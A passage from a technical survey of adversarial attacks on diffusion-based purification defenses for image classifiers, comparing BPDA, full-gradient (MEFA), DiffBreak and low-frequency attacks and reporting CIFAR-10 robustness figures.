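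Early tests made diffusion purification look strong against pixel attacks too. An attack has to work backwards through every purification step to find the gradient, which takes a lot of memory, so researchers approximated it. BPDA, for example, treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this approximation works for blurring or JPEG compression, but not for diffusion purifiers, which change the structure of even clean images.

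When *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) replaced BPDA with full gradients, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.45 to 46.84 per cent. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a separate estimate of 45.83 per cent and notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat the purifier's randomness.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found a way to compute exact gradients with little memory. They store the image after each purification step, then work backwards, recomputing one step at a time. The attack also averages gradients over several random purifications. With ε = 8/255, they obtained:

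| Purifier | Purifications per prediction | No attack (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure-style continuous diffusion | 1 | 89.00 | 45.69 |
| DiffPure-style continuous diffusion | 50 | 93.33 | 42.75 |
| Diffusion in discrete steps | 1 | 85.69 | 40.20 |
| Diffusion in discrete steps | 50 | 92.94 | 35.29 |

DiffPure's original evaluation gave 70.64 per cent. The new figures are close to the 44.71 per cent that Lau and colleagues measured for ordinary pixel training, although the networks and attacks differ. Diffusion purification therefore removes some adversarial noise, but far less than the first tests suggested.

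In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reject the idea that purification projects an attacked image onto the natural manifold. They prove that a gradient-based attack in effect targets the diffusion model, steering it towards outputs that the classifier misclassifies. The purifier itself then produces the adversarial example.

The 2025 conference version of *DiffBreak* adds that an attacker may submit the same image repeatedly. Accuracy measured on a single purification understates this risk. If a random purification fails 20 per cent of the time, an attacker has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

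Kassis and colleagues also designed a low-frequency attack, which makes smooth pixel changes guided by LPIPS. In tests by *TARO* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 to 0.0 per cent. Each of the three trials used only 64 images, but sampling error can't explain a result this extreme. *TARO*'s own purifier held up much better. The attack changes pixels, not a latent code, so smoothness alone can be enough to get past a purifier.

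*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purifiers respond to perturbations in different parts of an image. In most places, the purifiers weakened the perturbation or pushed it in a consistent direction. They restored the original response in fewer places.

Dai and colleagues report that existing purifiers work poorly on images that an attacker generates from an adversarial latent code. They propose blurring the image slightly and then sharpening it with a diffusion model trained on clean images. They reason that attacks of both kinds tend to stop just past the decision boundary, so a small change in the pixels may restore the correct label. In one test, rounding the pixel values of attacked images to whole numbers brought accuracy back to 38.25 per cent, and their blur filter raised it to 55.85 per cent.

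Those images came from a pixel attack, and rounding evidently undid many of its changes. The changes made by a latent attack that stops at the first wrong label may be fragile in the same way. OM-PGD-50 keeps raising the loss for all 50 steps, so it can move the image well past the decision boundary. Neither blurring nor sharpening would restore the missing tail of an 8.
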